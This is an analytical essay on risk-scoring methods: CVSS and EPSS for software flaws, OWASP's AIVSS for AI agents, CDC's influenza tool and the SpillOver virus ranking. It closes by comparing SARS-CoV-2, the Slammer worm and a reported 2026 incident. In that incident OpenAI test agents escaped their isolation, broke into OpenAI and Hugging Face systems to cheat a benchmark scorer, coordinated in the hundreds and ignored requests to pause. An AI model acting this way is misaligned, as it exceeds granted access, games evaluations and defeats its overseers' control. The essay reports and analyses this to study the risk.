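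FIRST took the 139,473 flaws that had a CVSS 3 score on 1 October 2023 and found signs of exploitation for 3,852 of them over the next 30 days. Of the 80,024 flaws that scored 7.0 or more, 3,166 showed such signs, or about 4 per cent. If a team had fixed all the high-scoring flaws, about 96 per cent of its repairs would have been to flaws with no known exploitation in that period.

By subtraction from the same figures, 59,449 flaws scored below 7.0, and attackers used 686 of them, or 1.2 per cent. Attackers were thus more than three times as likely to use a high-scoring flaw. CVSS scores carry more information about exploitation than critics usually acknowledge, but far too little to identify the flaws that need urgent fixes.

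Raters also disagree about the scores. Julia Wunder and colleagues, in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), surveyed 196 people who use CVSS and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws in a second survey, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings from before. They were inconsistent even though CVSS, unlike DREAD, gave them defined answers to choose from. Version 4.0 changes what happens after a rater has answered, so it can't fix this.

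### EPSS and the use of outcomes

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each published vulnerability in the next 30 days. GitHub (2024) explains that a score of 90.534 per cent at the 95th percentile means roughly a nine-in-ten chance of exploitation, higher than the chance for 95 per cent of other vulnerabilities. The percentile gives only a rank, and since attackers ignore most vulnerabilities, a vulnerability can rank above most others and still be unlikely to be exploited.

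EPSS rates flaws with a statistical model that learns from past cases which features are associated with exploitation, such as the type of software, the kind of flaw and whether somebody has published working attack code. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* explains that the first version used only 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet. The second, in March 2022, moved to machine learning and more than 1,000 variables. The weights come from the data, so no committee has to decide how much published attack code should count relative to the type of flaw.

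The makers can then wait 30 days and check which flaws attackers exploited. FIRST's 2023 comparison did this for CVSS and the third version of EPSS. Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploited, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flagged.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Of these, exploited | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% | 82.2% |
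| EPSS 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65.2% | 63.2% |

The EPSS rule requires less than a twentieth of the work that the CVSS rule does, but it missed 1,417 flaws that attackers used, about twice as many as the CVSS rule. A team could lower the EPSS threshold to catch more of them, though it would then have more repairs to make. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) therefore compares the two systems at equal coverage, which is fairer because it shows how much work each needs to catch the same share of attacks.

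Version 5 is the current one. Empirical Security (2026), the company that builds the model, announced it on 13 May as a 23 per cent improvement on version 4, and its *EPSS V5 Is Here* gave 15 June as the release date. The percentage is the company's own, and security teams can't tell from it how many attacks they would miss at their chosen threshold. For that they would need a new version of the table above.

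EPSS can be trained only on detected attacks. Its data come largely from sensors that watch for attack attempts across many networks, so they may never include a spy agency's quiet use of a flaw against three targets. It covers only flaws already on the public list. Its probability refers to exploitation somewhere in the world, while a particular hospital's chance of attack depends on which software it runs and how that software is set up.

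EPSS does not measure harm either. A flaw that lets attackers deface a web page could have the same EPSS score as one that lets them shut down a factory. To assess risk, an analyst also has to estimate the damage, and CVSS describes only the technical part of it. The rest depends on the organisation, since losing a server for a day can be a nuisance in one and a danger to life in another.

A model trained on past attacks could also become less accurate if attackers change their methods. The announcement of version 5 mentions this concern in connection with Mythos, an Anthropic AI model whose arrival led security teams to expect a surge in newly discovered flaws. If AI makes attack code much easier to write, attackers may start using kinds of flaw that were previously not worth the effort. This is called adaptability in comparisons of catastrophic risks. EPSS handles it reasonably well because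 its makers recalculate the scores every day and can retrain the model. They would also find out within weeks if its predictions had become inaccurate.

They can do so because attacks on software are common. Jacobs reports evidence of about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities every month. Pandemics arrive a few times a century, so someone who estimated each new virus's probability of causing one could see too few cases in a lifetime to tell good forecasts from lucky ones. Smaller outbreaks would provide more data, but the attributes that predict them may not predict a catastrophe.

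### Scores for AI agents

Several groups have tried to extend these scores to AI agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out actions with software tools. The best-known attempt is the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. The current draft dates from 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP wants organisations to use the scores when deciding whether to keep running an agent, limit its features or switch it off.

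According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score of a published vulnerability and combines it with an "Agentic AI Risk Score", a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. The score is meant to reflect what the agent can do and reach in its particular setting. CVSS has a gap here, because the same flaw matters less in a chatbot that can only answer questions than in an agent that can send money or delete files.

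The arithmetic brings back a problem that CVSS 4.0 had partly fixed. The base score comes from an expert ranking, and multiplying a rank by a factor has no clear meaning. The adjusted scores could still rank agents usefully, but someone would have to check this.

It is not yet known whether AIVSS passes such a check. One test would have several raters score the same agents to see if they agree. A second would follow a large number of agents to see if those with high scores came to more harm. The rater test needs few resources and could start now. The second test needs a record of which agents attackers tried to subvert and which attempts worked, similar to the data behind EPSS. Until somebody has done both, AIVSS is closer to DREAD than to EPSS, although its terms are defined more carefully than DREAD's.

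AIVSS is also limited because it starts from a published vulnerability, which is a defect in a particular product that somebody has found and listed. An agent that does damage because it pursues its task in a way nobody intended may have no such defect, and so no base score. This is a serious omission for the catastrophic risks that Manheim had in mind, such as AI systems that are dangerous in themselves. AIVSS suits the narrower problem of a criminal who takes over someone else's agent.

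### What the attack surface metric assumes

Manadhata and colleagues could measure an FTP server's attack surface because they had its source code. The code defines the program's boundary, and an analyst with the right tools can list the methods that exchange data across it. Each method runs with a privilege and needs an access right that the operating system defines. The list is the same for every attacker and stays the same until a programmer changes the code.

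A human body meets some of these conditions. It has a boundary, and doctors can list the main routes across it, such as the airways, the gut and broken skin. But the routes that matter depend on the attacker. A virus enters a cell by attaching to particular molecules on the cell's surface, and a mutation can let the virus use a molecule it couldn't use before, which gives the body a new entry point even though the body hasn't changed. The body's defences also change. After vaccination or infection, the same airway is harder for a virus to get through, and the difficulty varies from person to person and year to year. An analyst could perhaps estimate an attack surface for one pathogen in one population at one time, but the result would be closer to an epidemiologist's table of susceptibility than to a property of the human body.

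The metric also treats the target as a single system. In an epidemic, each infected person can infect others, so the harm depends heavily on how many people they meet. If the residents of two towns had identical bodies, the attack surface per person would be the same in both, but the more crowded town could have a far larger outbreak.

A society doesn't have the kind of boundary that measuring an attack surface requires. A court, for example, depends on its computers, its staff, the honesty of witnesses and the public's willingness to obey its rulings, and an attacker could exploit any of these. Some entry points can be counted, such as the court's computers that accept connections from the internet. But an attacker could also deceive a clerk with a forged message, and no list can contain every false message a clerk might believe. Attackers may also invent entry points that didn't exist before.

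An analyst could still measure parts of a society, and a count of exposed machines would help the people protecting them. But Manadhata and colleagues gave no reason to think that a score of 300 means the same danger for a file server as for a mail server, and an airway and a court have even less in common than the two servers do.

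## Risk scores for pathogens

Many influenza viruses circulate in birds, pigs and other animals, and occasionally one starts to spread among people who have little immunity to it. Nobody can prepare a vaccine against all of them, so the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) scores them with its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT). Officials use the scores to help decide which viruses to study further or make a vaccine against. Each score is a weighted sum of ten attributes, and CDC publishes enough of the arithmetic for outsiders to check it.

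### Ten elements and two questions

CDC gives each virus two scores. The emergence score measures the risk that the virus could achieve sustained human-to-human transmission. The impact score measures the risk of serious harm if it does, through deaths, hospital admissions and disrupted services. Emergence is roughly the probability in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, and impact is the consequence. CDC reports the two scores separately and never combines them.

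Both questions use the same ten attributes, which CDC calls risk elements. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*, the agency's public guide to the method, puts them in three groups:

- **The virus:** its genetic diversity and known genetic markers of human disease, whether it binds better to human or animal cells, how well it spreads between laboratory animals, and how well antiviral drugs should work against it.
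- **The human population:** existing immunity, the severity of the disease, and "antigenic relatedness", which is how closely the virus matches existing vaccines.
- **Ecology and epidemiology:** human infections so far, the kinds of animals infected and people's contact with them, and how widespread the virus is in animals around the world.

Experts score each element in their own field from 1 to 10, where 10 is the greatest risk, and CDC averages their scores. *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) describes the written criteria they use. For antiviral drugs, a virus gets 1 to 3 if there is no evidence of meaningful resistance to any approved drug. It gets 4 to 7 if it resists an older class of drugs but not the neuraminidase inhibitors, such as oseltamivir, and 8 to 10 if it resists at least one of those inhibitors. As with Microsoft's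 bug bar, raters choose the description that fits, but they must still use their own judgment to pick a score within its range, such as a 4 or a 7.

### How a ranking becomes a set of weights

CDC's experts never had to put a number on an element's importance. At a meeting in 2011, according to the technical appendix of *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk*, they picked the element that would best help them answer a question, set it aside, picked the best of the remaining nine, and so on. They did this once for emergence and once for impact. Trock and her colleagues then used a standard formula that turns a rank k among K elements into a weight:

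w(k) = (1/K) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + ... + 1/K)

With ten elements, the first has a weight of (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10)/10 = 0.2929. The second weight leaves the 1 out of the sum and is 0.1929, the third also leaves out the 1/2 and is 0.1429, and so on down to 0.01 for the tenth. Trock and her colleagues print the last weight as 0.001, which looks like an error because their weights then add up to about 0.99 instead of 1. CDC's later reports use 0.01.

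The formula spares experts a difficult judgement and makes it harder for them to inflate the weight of their own speciality. However, it gives the first element about one and a half times the weight of the second, whether the experts thought them almost equal or far apart. In a survey of 29 experts, receptor binding and population immunity tied for third place for emergence, but the formula requires a strict order, so one got a weight of 0.1429 and the other 0.1096. Most of the experts called antiviral treatment and disease severity "not relevant" to emergence, but both still received small positive weights. The experts also ranked the elements by general importance, whereas British guidance recommends ranking them by how much it matters to move from the lowest score to the highest.

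The weights differ greatly between the questions about impact and emergence. Disease severity ranks first for impact, with a weight of 0.2929, but ninth for emergence, with a weight of 0.0211. Transmission between laboratory animals has more weight for emergence (0.1929) than for impact (0.0336).

This can reverse the order of two viruses. Trock and colleagues scored an H5N1 bird flu virus found in Vietnam and an H3N2 variant virus, a type that Americans mostly caught from pigs. The H3N2 virus scored higher on emergence (6.55 to 5.18), and the H5N1 virus scored higher on impact (6.60 to 5.42). Each virus's ten element scores were the same in both calculations. The H3N2 virus spread far better between laboratory animals, and the H5N1 virus caused worse disease. A third virus, from a North American duck, scored below both on all ten elements, so both dominate it.

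How much severity should count in a comparison of risks therefore depends on what the comparison is for. Someone choosing which virus to watch for signs of spread needs different weights from someone planning hospital capacity.

### An H5N1 virus from Texas

In spring 2024, H5N1 was spreading among American dairy cattle and had infected several farm workers. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024) gives the scores for a virus from a human case in Texas, which experts from six federal bodies submitted by 26 June.

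| Element | Score | Emergence weight | Impact weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 4.75 | 0.2929 | 0.1429 |
| Transmission in laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.1929 | 0.0336 |
| Receptor binding | 3.00 | 0.1429 | 0.0646 |
| Population immunity | 9.14 | 0.1096 | 0.1929 |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 0.0846 | 0.0100 |
| Genomic analysis | 6.50 | 0.0646 | 0.0479 |
| Antigenic relatedness | 4.71 | 0.0479 | 0.0846 |
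| Global distribution in animals | 6.17 | 0.0336 | 0.0211 |
| Disease severity | 6.71 | 0.0211 | 0.2929 |
| Antiviral treatment | 3.40 | 0.0100 | 0.1096 |
| **Weighted total** | | **5.79** | **6.12** |

Human infections contribute 4.75 × 0.2929 = 1.39 points to the emergence score, and transmission in laboratory animals contributes 7.00 × 0.1929 = 1.35. The other eight elements bring the total to 5.79. Severity and population immunity together contribute 3.73 of the 6.12 points in the impact score.

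Population immunity scored 9.14 because hardly anyone has antibodies against this virus. Receptor binding scored only 3.00 because the virus still strongly preferred the receptors typical of birds. Transmission scored 7.00 after an experiment showed some airborne spread between ferrets, which had not been clearly shown for the virus's close relatives.

The weights matter less here than in the comparison of H5N1 with H3N2. An unweighted average of the ten scores would be 5.84, almost the same as the emergence score of 5.79. Swapping the weights of receptor binding and population immunity, which tied for third place in the survey, would raise the emergence score to 6.00.

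Both totals fall in CDC's "moderate" band, which runs from 4.0 to 7.9. They stayed there when CDC recalculated them with the lowest and highest scores for the two elements on which its experts differed noticeably. That test is not very demanding, because the band is nearly four points wide and an average of ten elements rarely falls near either end of the scale. On CDC's chart of previously scored viruses, the highest value on either question was 7.5, so none of them counted as high risk. An official learns more from the virus's rank than from its band. It ranked sixth for emergence and seventh for impact in a comparison with fifteen others.

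### What the scores leave out

CDC states that IRAT does not predict future pandemics or assess the immediate risk to the public, which it called low at the time. An emergence score of 5.79 does not mean a 58 per cent probability. CDC assesses present danger separately, and its *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025) put the risk from H5N1 at low for the general population and moderate to high for people in contact with potentially infected animals. The low rating for the general population is compatible with IRAT's moderate rating, which describes the danger if the virus changes rather than the danger now.

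The tool still needs to be tested, though the disclaimer about prediction is fair. If officials choose vaccines partly by score, they must believe that high-scoring viruses are more likely than low-scoring ones to start a pandemic, or would cause a worse one. That belief is a forecast about groups of viruses, even if it doesn't specify which virus will cause a pandemic or when. Influenza pandemics are too rare for CDC to check this forecast the way the makers of EPSS check theirs, so nobody yet knows whether a virus that scores 6 is more dangerous than one that scores 5.

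The scores also depend on how much scientists know. In April 2013, CDC scored an H7N9 bird flu virus that had just begun to infect people in China. No results existed on its spread between laboratory animals, and CDC scored that element of the assessment 1.0, the lowest possible risk. A month later, the first results arrived and the element rose to 7.0. This added 1.16 points to the emergence score, but small changes in other elements reduced the net rise to 1.0, from 5.2 to 6.2. The impact score, in which the same element has little weight, barely changed.

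New information can also lower a score. CDC first scored the H3N2 variant in 2011, when doctors had confirmed 12 human cases. By the second scoring they had confirmed 321, yet the variant's emergence score fell from 6.5 to 6.1 and its impact score from 5.4 to 4.5. Trock and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to studies of blood samples, which found that many adults already had antibodies that reacted to the virus. They also warn that the numerical score "may create a sense of precision that is unfounded".

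### SpillOver's ranking of 887 viruses

CDC's method needs a lot of data, and scientists have far more data on influenza than on most animal viruses. Grange, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tried to rank these other viruses in *Ranking the risk of animal-to-human spillover for newly discovered viruses*. Their web tool, SpillOver, estimates the risk that a virus from wild animals will infect people and then spread among them. The team used it to rank 887 viruses, most of them newly discovered in a programme that tested almost 75,000 wild animals.

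Grange and colleagues started with 50 possible risk factors, and 65 experts rated how much each contributes to the risk, from 0 to 3. The experts also rated their own expertise on every factor, and the answer of a self-described master counted 16 times as much as a novice's. The researchers averaged the answers to get a weight for each factor and dropped those below 2, except for two that earlier research supported. They also dropped several for lack of data, which left 31.

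Each virus then gets a level from 0 to 5 on each factor. Its points for a factor are the weight times the level, divided by 3. For example, a virus found where livestock are dense gets the top level of 5 on a factor with a weight of 2.175, so it gets 2.175 × 5/3, or about 3.6 points. The virus's total score is the sum of its points on all 31 factors.

Because of the cut-off at 2, all but two of SpillOver's weights lie between 2 and 3, so the heaviest of these is at most 1.5 times the lightest. In IRAT, the heaviest element has 29 times the weight of the lightest. Expert opinion therefore affects SpillOver's ranking mainly through the choice of factors, and much less through their weights.

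The top twelve viruses were all already known to infect people:

| Rank | Virus | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lassa virus | 91.18 |
| 2 | SARS-CoV-2 | 87.14 |
| 3 | Ebola virus | 87.00 |
| 4 | Seoul virus | 86.49 |
| 5 | Nipah virus | 86.49 |
| 6 | Hepatitis E virus | 86.38 |
| 7 | Marburg virus | 85.70 |
| 8 | SARS-CoV (the 2003 SARS virus) | 85.04 |
| 9 | Simian immunodeficiency virus | 84.78 |
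| 10 | Rabies virus | 84.69 |
| 11 | Lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus | 84.61 |
| 12 | Simian foamy virus | 83.99 |

Monkeypox virus came 24th. Only about three points separate second place from twelfth, so small changes in the data could easily reorder them.

Another difficulty with the list is that SpillOver combines two risks in one number. *Through an ecological lens* separates "spillover risk", the danger that an animal virus will infect people, from "epidemic potential", its ability to keep spreading between them. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but it is a poor candidate for a pandemic because it practically never passes from one person to another. West Nile virus infects thousands of Americans a year but has no epidemic potential in this sense, because mosquitoes spread it mainly among birds. A high SpillOver score may mean that a virus often infects people,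 that it spreads well among them, or some mixture of the two.

### The circularity objection

Grange and colleagues presented the high ranks of known human viruses as validation of their tool. Budeski and Lipsitch (2025), in *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction*, pointed out that 8 of the tool's 31 factors depend wholly or partly on evidence that a virus has already infected people or spread widely among them. These eight include the three factors that the experts weighted most heavily. A virus that has infected people gets points for that, and its high rank then appears to confirm that the tool can recognise such viruses.

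Budeski and Lipsitch removed the eight factors, kept everything else the same and recalculated the scores. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate human viruses from the others, fell from 0.94 to 0.73. It is the probability that a randomly chosen human virus scores higher than a randomly chosen virus from the other group, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Nine new viruses also entered the top ten. Eight of them, seven coronaviruses and a hantavirus, have no known human infections, and the ninth is a coronavirus that does infect people. SARS-CoV-2, which by then ranked first, fell to seventh.

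Grange and colleagues partly addressed this in their 2021 paper. They acknowledged that well-documented spillovers raise the scores of known viruses, and said that they did not intend the framework to predict the origins, impact or timing of pandemics. Past spillovers are also good evidence about a virus like Ebola, which has infected people repeatedly and will probably do so again. But they support only the ranking of known viruses, and give no reason to trust the scores of the hundreds of new ones, which the tool is mainly meant to assess.

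Even 0.73 may be too high. When researchers have found a virus in several places or species, SpillOver uses the worst value on each factor, so a low-risk result can't offset a high-risk one. Viruses studied for decades have therefore had more chances to receive high-risk values. Two of the three remaining factors that best separated human viruses from the rest were the number of host species and the geographical range in animals, and both tend to grow the longer researchers look. Howard and his colleagues left known bugs out of their measure of attack surface for the same reason.

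IRAT also uses human infections, and gives them the greatest weight when scoring emergence. This isn't circular, because CDC scores only viruses that don't yet spread easily between people, and the emergence question is whether they will. Experts can use a few infections among farm workers as evidence before that happens.

Budeski and Lipsitch suggest that a better test of SpillOver would be to score the viruses from past spillovers using only what scientists knew beforehand, and see whether they ranked high. They concede that reconstructing past knowledge would be difficult. They also doubt that the factors should be added together, since a virus must meet several conditions at once to infect a person. A virus that can't enter human cells doesn't become dangerous because more bats carry it, but adding the factors would still raise its score.

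### WHO's move from named pathogens to families

No list of viruses can be complete. Grange and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1.67 million undescribed viruses in mammals and birds, up to half of which might be able to infect people. Their own list has 887 viruses, or about one for every 1,900 undescribed ones.

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced this problem with its list of priority diseases, which guides research on vaccines, drugs and tests. In 2018 the list included "Disease X", a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified. Like Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for unforeseen scenarios, the Disease X entry shows governments that the list is incomplete, but a laboratory can't begin work on a vaccine against an unidentified pathogen.

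In 2024, WHO shifted the emphasis to whole families of viruses, along with a group of bacteria. It still names priority pathogens, but it also names prototypes, which are representative members that scientists can study in depth to learn how to counter their relatives. If an unknown virus then appears, scientists will probably already know which part of the viruses in its family a vaccine should target. Work on earlier coronaviruses helped the designers of COVID-19 vaccines in this way.

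A prototype is useful only if its relatives resemble it in the way that matters for the vaccine or drug. That condition is demanding, as influenza shows, because manufacturers have to update the seasonal vaccine regularly even for closely related strains. The family approach suits decisions about long-term research, but it doesn't help an official choose which of two known bird flu viruses to put in this year's vaccine stockpile. IRAT can give some guidance on that choice, since it is suited to decisions about particular strains that are already circulating.

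### Attack surface, adaptability and proliferation

Several of CDC's elements together correspond to an attack surface. They cover whether the virus can enter human cells (receptor binding), how much resistance it meets in people (population immunity), and how often people come into contact with it (infections in animals). The scores apply to one particular virus, so CDC has to score each new one.

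No element measures adaptability directly. Genomic analysis comes closest, because it covers mutation and the exchange of genes between viruses. Antiviral treatment and antigenic relatedness cover how well current drugs and vaccines should work, but not how quickly the virus could escape them. Repeated scoring gives some idea of change over time. CDC's emergence scores for viruses from this branch of H5N1 rose from 4.4 in March 2022 to 5.1 in April 2023 and 5.8 in June 2024. Two others scored in March 2025 were slightly lower. The scores are for different strains, and the evidence also improved, so they reflect changes in both the virus and what was known about it.

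The virus still has plenty of opportunity to change. The UN's food agency and the world bodies for animal and human health (FAO, WOAH and WHO, 2026) reported more than 3,700 detections of H5 viruses in wild birds in the United States since their previous assessment, and the first infections in northern elephant seals, in California in February 2026.

IRAT covers proliferation well when it means the spread of the virus itself, with elements for transmission between laboratory animals, human infections and global distribution in animals. None of its ten elements covers how easily people can pass on the ability to make a virus, because CDC designed IRAT for viruses that emerge from animals. An analyst who reused these elements to compare pathogens with AI or cyber attacks would therefore leave out deliberate misuse.

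Disease severity corresponds roughly to the damage a cyber attack can do, and antiviral treatment to the tools available to stop it. The two elements about animals have no such equivalent. An influenza virus can disappear from people and keep evolving in ducks or pigs until a version appears that can infect people again. Old malware can survive for years on neglected machines, but it doesn't normally turn by chance into something that can attack a new kind of computer. Population immunity has only a partial equivalent, because people who recover from one strain often keep some protection against related ones, whereas a computer cleaned of malware remains just as vulnerable until someone fixes the flaw.

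## A virus, a computer worm and an AI incident on three axes

A commenter on Manheim's post asked where AI is closer to a computer worm than to a biological virus. Comparing three events gives a rough answer: the spread of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19; the Slammer worm of January 2003; and a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. None of the sources on these events proposes this comparison, and another analyst could reasonably choose different axes, dates or rankings.

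### The three events

SARS-CoV-2 began spreading in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. Governments have reported about seven million deaths from it, and the true number is probably much higher.

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. The Slammer worm attacked machines running a version of Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. It carried no instructions to damage anything, but its copies sent out so much traffic that networks failed. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working and an emergency call centre in Washington State lost its data-entry terminals.

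The AI incident began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards off to find out the most its models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

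Two researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first account, on 21 July, that the agents were after the test's solutions. The investigators had far more data than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their counts are the best available but less reliable than a count of infected machines.

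### Attack surface

Almost nobody had immunity to SARS-CoV-2 at the start, so it could infect most of the world's 7.8 billion people. Slammer could infect only machines with one particular flaw. Moore and his colleagues saw 74,856 infected internet addresses in the first half-hour. That is a lower bound, because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever contacting the networks the researchers were watching.

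The agents' attack surface has no comparable number. They entered the internal systems of two companies and used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Those statements don't cover what else the agents could have reached. An analyst can define Slammer's attack surface after the fact because the worm used a single known flaw. The agents searched for flaws as they went, so their attack surface depended on their skill at searching and the time they had. Manadhata and colleagues' software metric assumes that every attacker faces the same list of entry points, which wasn't true in this case.

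As with Manheim's lists, the size also depends on whether an analyst counts entry points or later harm. Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, but it also harmed everyone who depended on the networks those machines overloaded, and nobody has a figure for that wider harm.

Defenders' ability to shrink the attack surface is easier to compare. Microsoft's patch permanently protected a machine from Slammer. Network operators could also block the worm's traffic. Moore and his colleagues call this an ideal case for filtering, because the worm used a channel that few people needed for anything else. If it had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm.

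Vaccination and infection shrink a virus's attack surface much less reliably. Immunity to SARS-CoV-2 protected people well against severe illness, but its protection against infection faded within months, and new variants evaded much of it. A person could therefore leave the attack surface and later return to it.

In the AI incident, Hugging Face fixed the flaws that the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. These measures, which resemble patching, closed those routes. But OpenAI had already tried something similar on its own systems, and the agents found another way through the same day. OpenAI could also deactivate the model because it held the files, an option that no health ministry has against a virus. After the incident, it encrypted the files and cut off its own researchers' access.

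The virus is the hardest to shrink, followed by the AI agents and then the worm. The agents' second place is the least certain. Ranking the events by the number of machines affected would put the worm above the agents, since OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, not tens of thousands.

### Adaptability

Days would be a poor unit for comparing how fast a virus and a program adapt, because everything about the program happens faster, including the defence. Dividing one time by another removes the unit:

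adaptation ratio = time the threat needs to change ÷ time defenders need to field a defence

The defence arrives before the threat changes if the ratio is above 1, and after it changes if the ratio is below 1.

For SARS-CoV-2, the answer depends on which change and which vaccine the analyst picks. Chinese scientists published the genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed large trials on 2 December, 326 days later. The table's first two rows start from the genome's publication, and the last starts from the day the World Health Organization named Omicron.

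| Change in the virus | Days to change | Defence | Days to field it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, a variant of concern on 18 December 2020 | 342 | First vaccine | 326 | 1.0 |
| Omicron, named on 26 November 2021 | 685 | First vaccine | 326 | 2.1 |
| BA.4 and BA.5, variants of concern in Europe on 12 May 2022 | 167 | First vaccine adapted to Omicron, 15 August 2022 | 262 | 0.6 |

Alpha probably shouldn't count as an adaptation to the vaccines. It spread faster than earlier strains, but it appeared before mass vaccination and the vaccines worked well against it. Omicron did infect large numbers of vaccinated people, and if we count it as the adaptation, the first vaccine arrived well before it. The adapted vaccine was late, because by the time Britain approved a version based on the original Omicron strain, BA.5 had already replaced that strain.

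It is also generous to count a vaccine as fielded once it is authorised. Only about half of the world's people had completed a first course of vaccination by the end of 2021, 720 days after the genome appeared. If that date is used instead, Omicron's ratio falls from 2.1 to just under 1.

Slammer's code never changed, so it cannot be given a finite ratio. On 24 July 2002, Microsoft (2002) published a patch for the flaw the worm would exploit, rated the flaw critical and told administrators to install the patch immediately. Slammer appeared 185 days later and still infected at least 75,000 unpatched machines. Its adaptability, the lowest of the three threats, had little to do with how much trouble it caused.

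Slammer was hard to stop because it spread so fast. It infected nearly all its targets in the first 10 minutes, while many sites began filtering its traffic within an hour. Dividing the time the threat took to spread by the time the response took gives 10/60, or about 0.17. The ratio for SARS-CoV-2 is almost the same. The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic 60 days after the genome's publication, and the response took 326 days, which gives 0.18. The match is partly luck, since the WHO could have used the word a few weeks earlier or later. But in both cases the threat had spread almost everywhere before the main response began, although Slammer took minutes and SARS-CoV-2 took months.

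*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage with both pathogens and cyber attacks, because cures for engineered pathogens take a long time to develop and the software that runs power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years. The paper gives no measurements to support this, but the two events fit the argument reasonably well. Scientists needed most of a year to produce and test a vaccine. Microsoft had a patch ready, but people were slow to install it. More research funding would have shortened the wait for a vaccine but not the delay in installing the patch.

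Hendrycks and his colleagues make an exception for software that updates often, such as the Chrome browser. That exception now looks weaker. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report on Firefox, a similar browser. A freely downloadable AI model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks were ready before users could install the fixes, whereas Slammer's victims had six months to install the patch.

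The agents in the July incident adapted much faster than the virus. Their activity knocked out an internal OpenAI service on 4 July, and the company's security team opened an incident the next day. By 8 July the team had rebuilt the service, removed the agents' access and tightened its controls. OpenAI's timeline shows agents regaining unintended internet access that same day. The agents therefore took at most one day to adapt, compared with three days for the defence, a ratio below 0.33.

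The true ratio could be far lower, because the timeline gives dates, not hours. It would also be lower if measured from late May, when agents first reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed this, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how much it mattered. Counting the 43 days from 26 May to 8 July would make the ratio about 0.02. Once OpenAI had deactivated the model, however, the agents had no way to adapt.

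It is also unclear whether the agents responded to the defence as a virus does under pressure from vaccines. The rebuild had wiped the messages that earlier agents left for one another, and OpenAI then started new evaluation runs. The new agents may have found their own way through a system they had never seen. However, their model's training had rewarded some similar behaviour in the preceding weeks. Behaviour therefore changed both over weeks of training and within hours during a test. The first kind of change is a little like evolution, but the second has no equivalent in the virus or the worm.

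Coordination made the fast kind of change more powerful. Agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, and within a few hours more than 50 had joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours.

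However, the agents weren't especially good at judging what they needed. They inferred from a published paper that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and spent days trying to get around that check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it. They also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

The AI agents therefore rank first on adaptability, the virus second and the worm last. This ranking holds for all three of the virus's ratios (the lowest is 0.6), provided the analyst judges the agents by the rebuild of 8 July rather than the later shutdown.

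### Proliferation by copying

Doubling times measure ease of proliferation in its first sense, how easily the thing itself spreads. Early estimates of the doubling time of COVID-19 cases in China ranged from 2–3 days to more than seven days. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), an earlier analysis by the same team, gives Slammer's doubling time as 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second.

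That analysis also estimates that each copy of the worm infected about seven machines a minute. If new copies started infecting others at once, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every 6 seconds rather than every 8.5, so one of the two figures must be slightly off. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with the virus, which took days to double. At 8.5 seconds, Slammer doubled about 25,000 to 75,000 times as fast.

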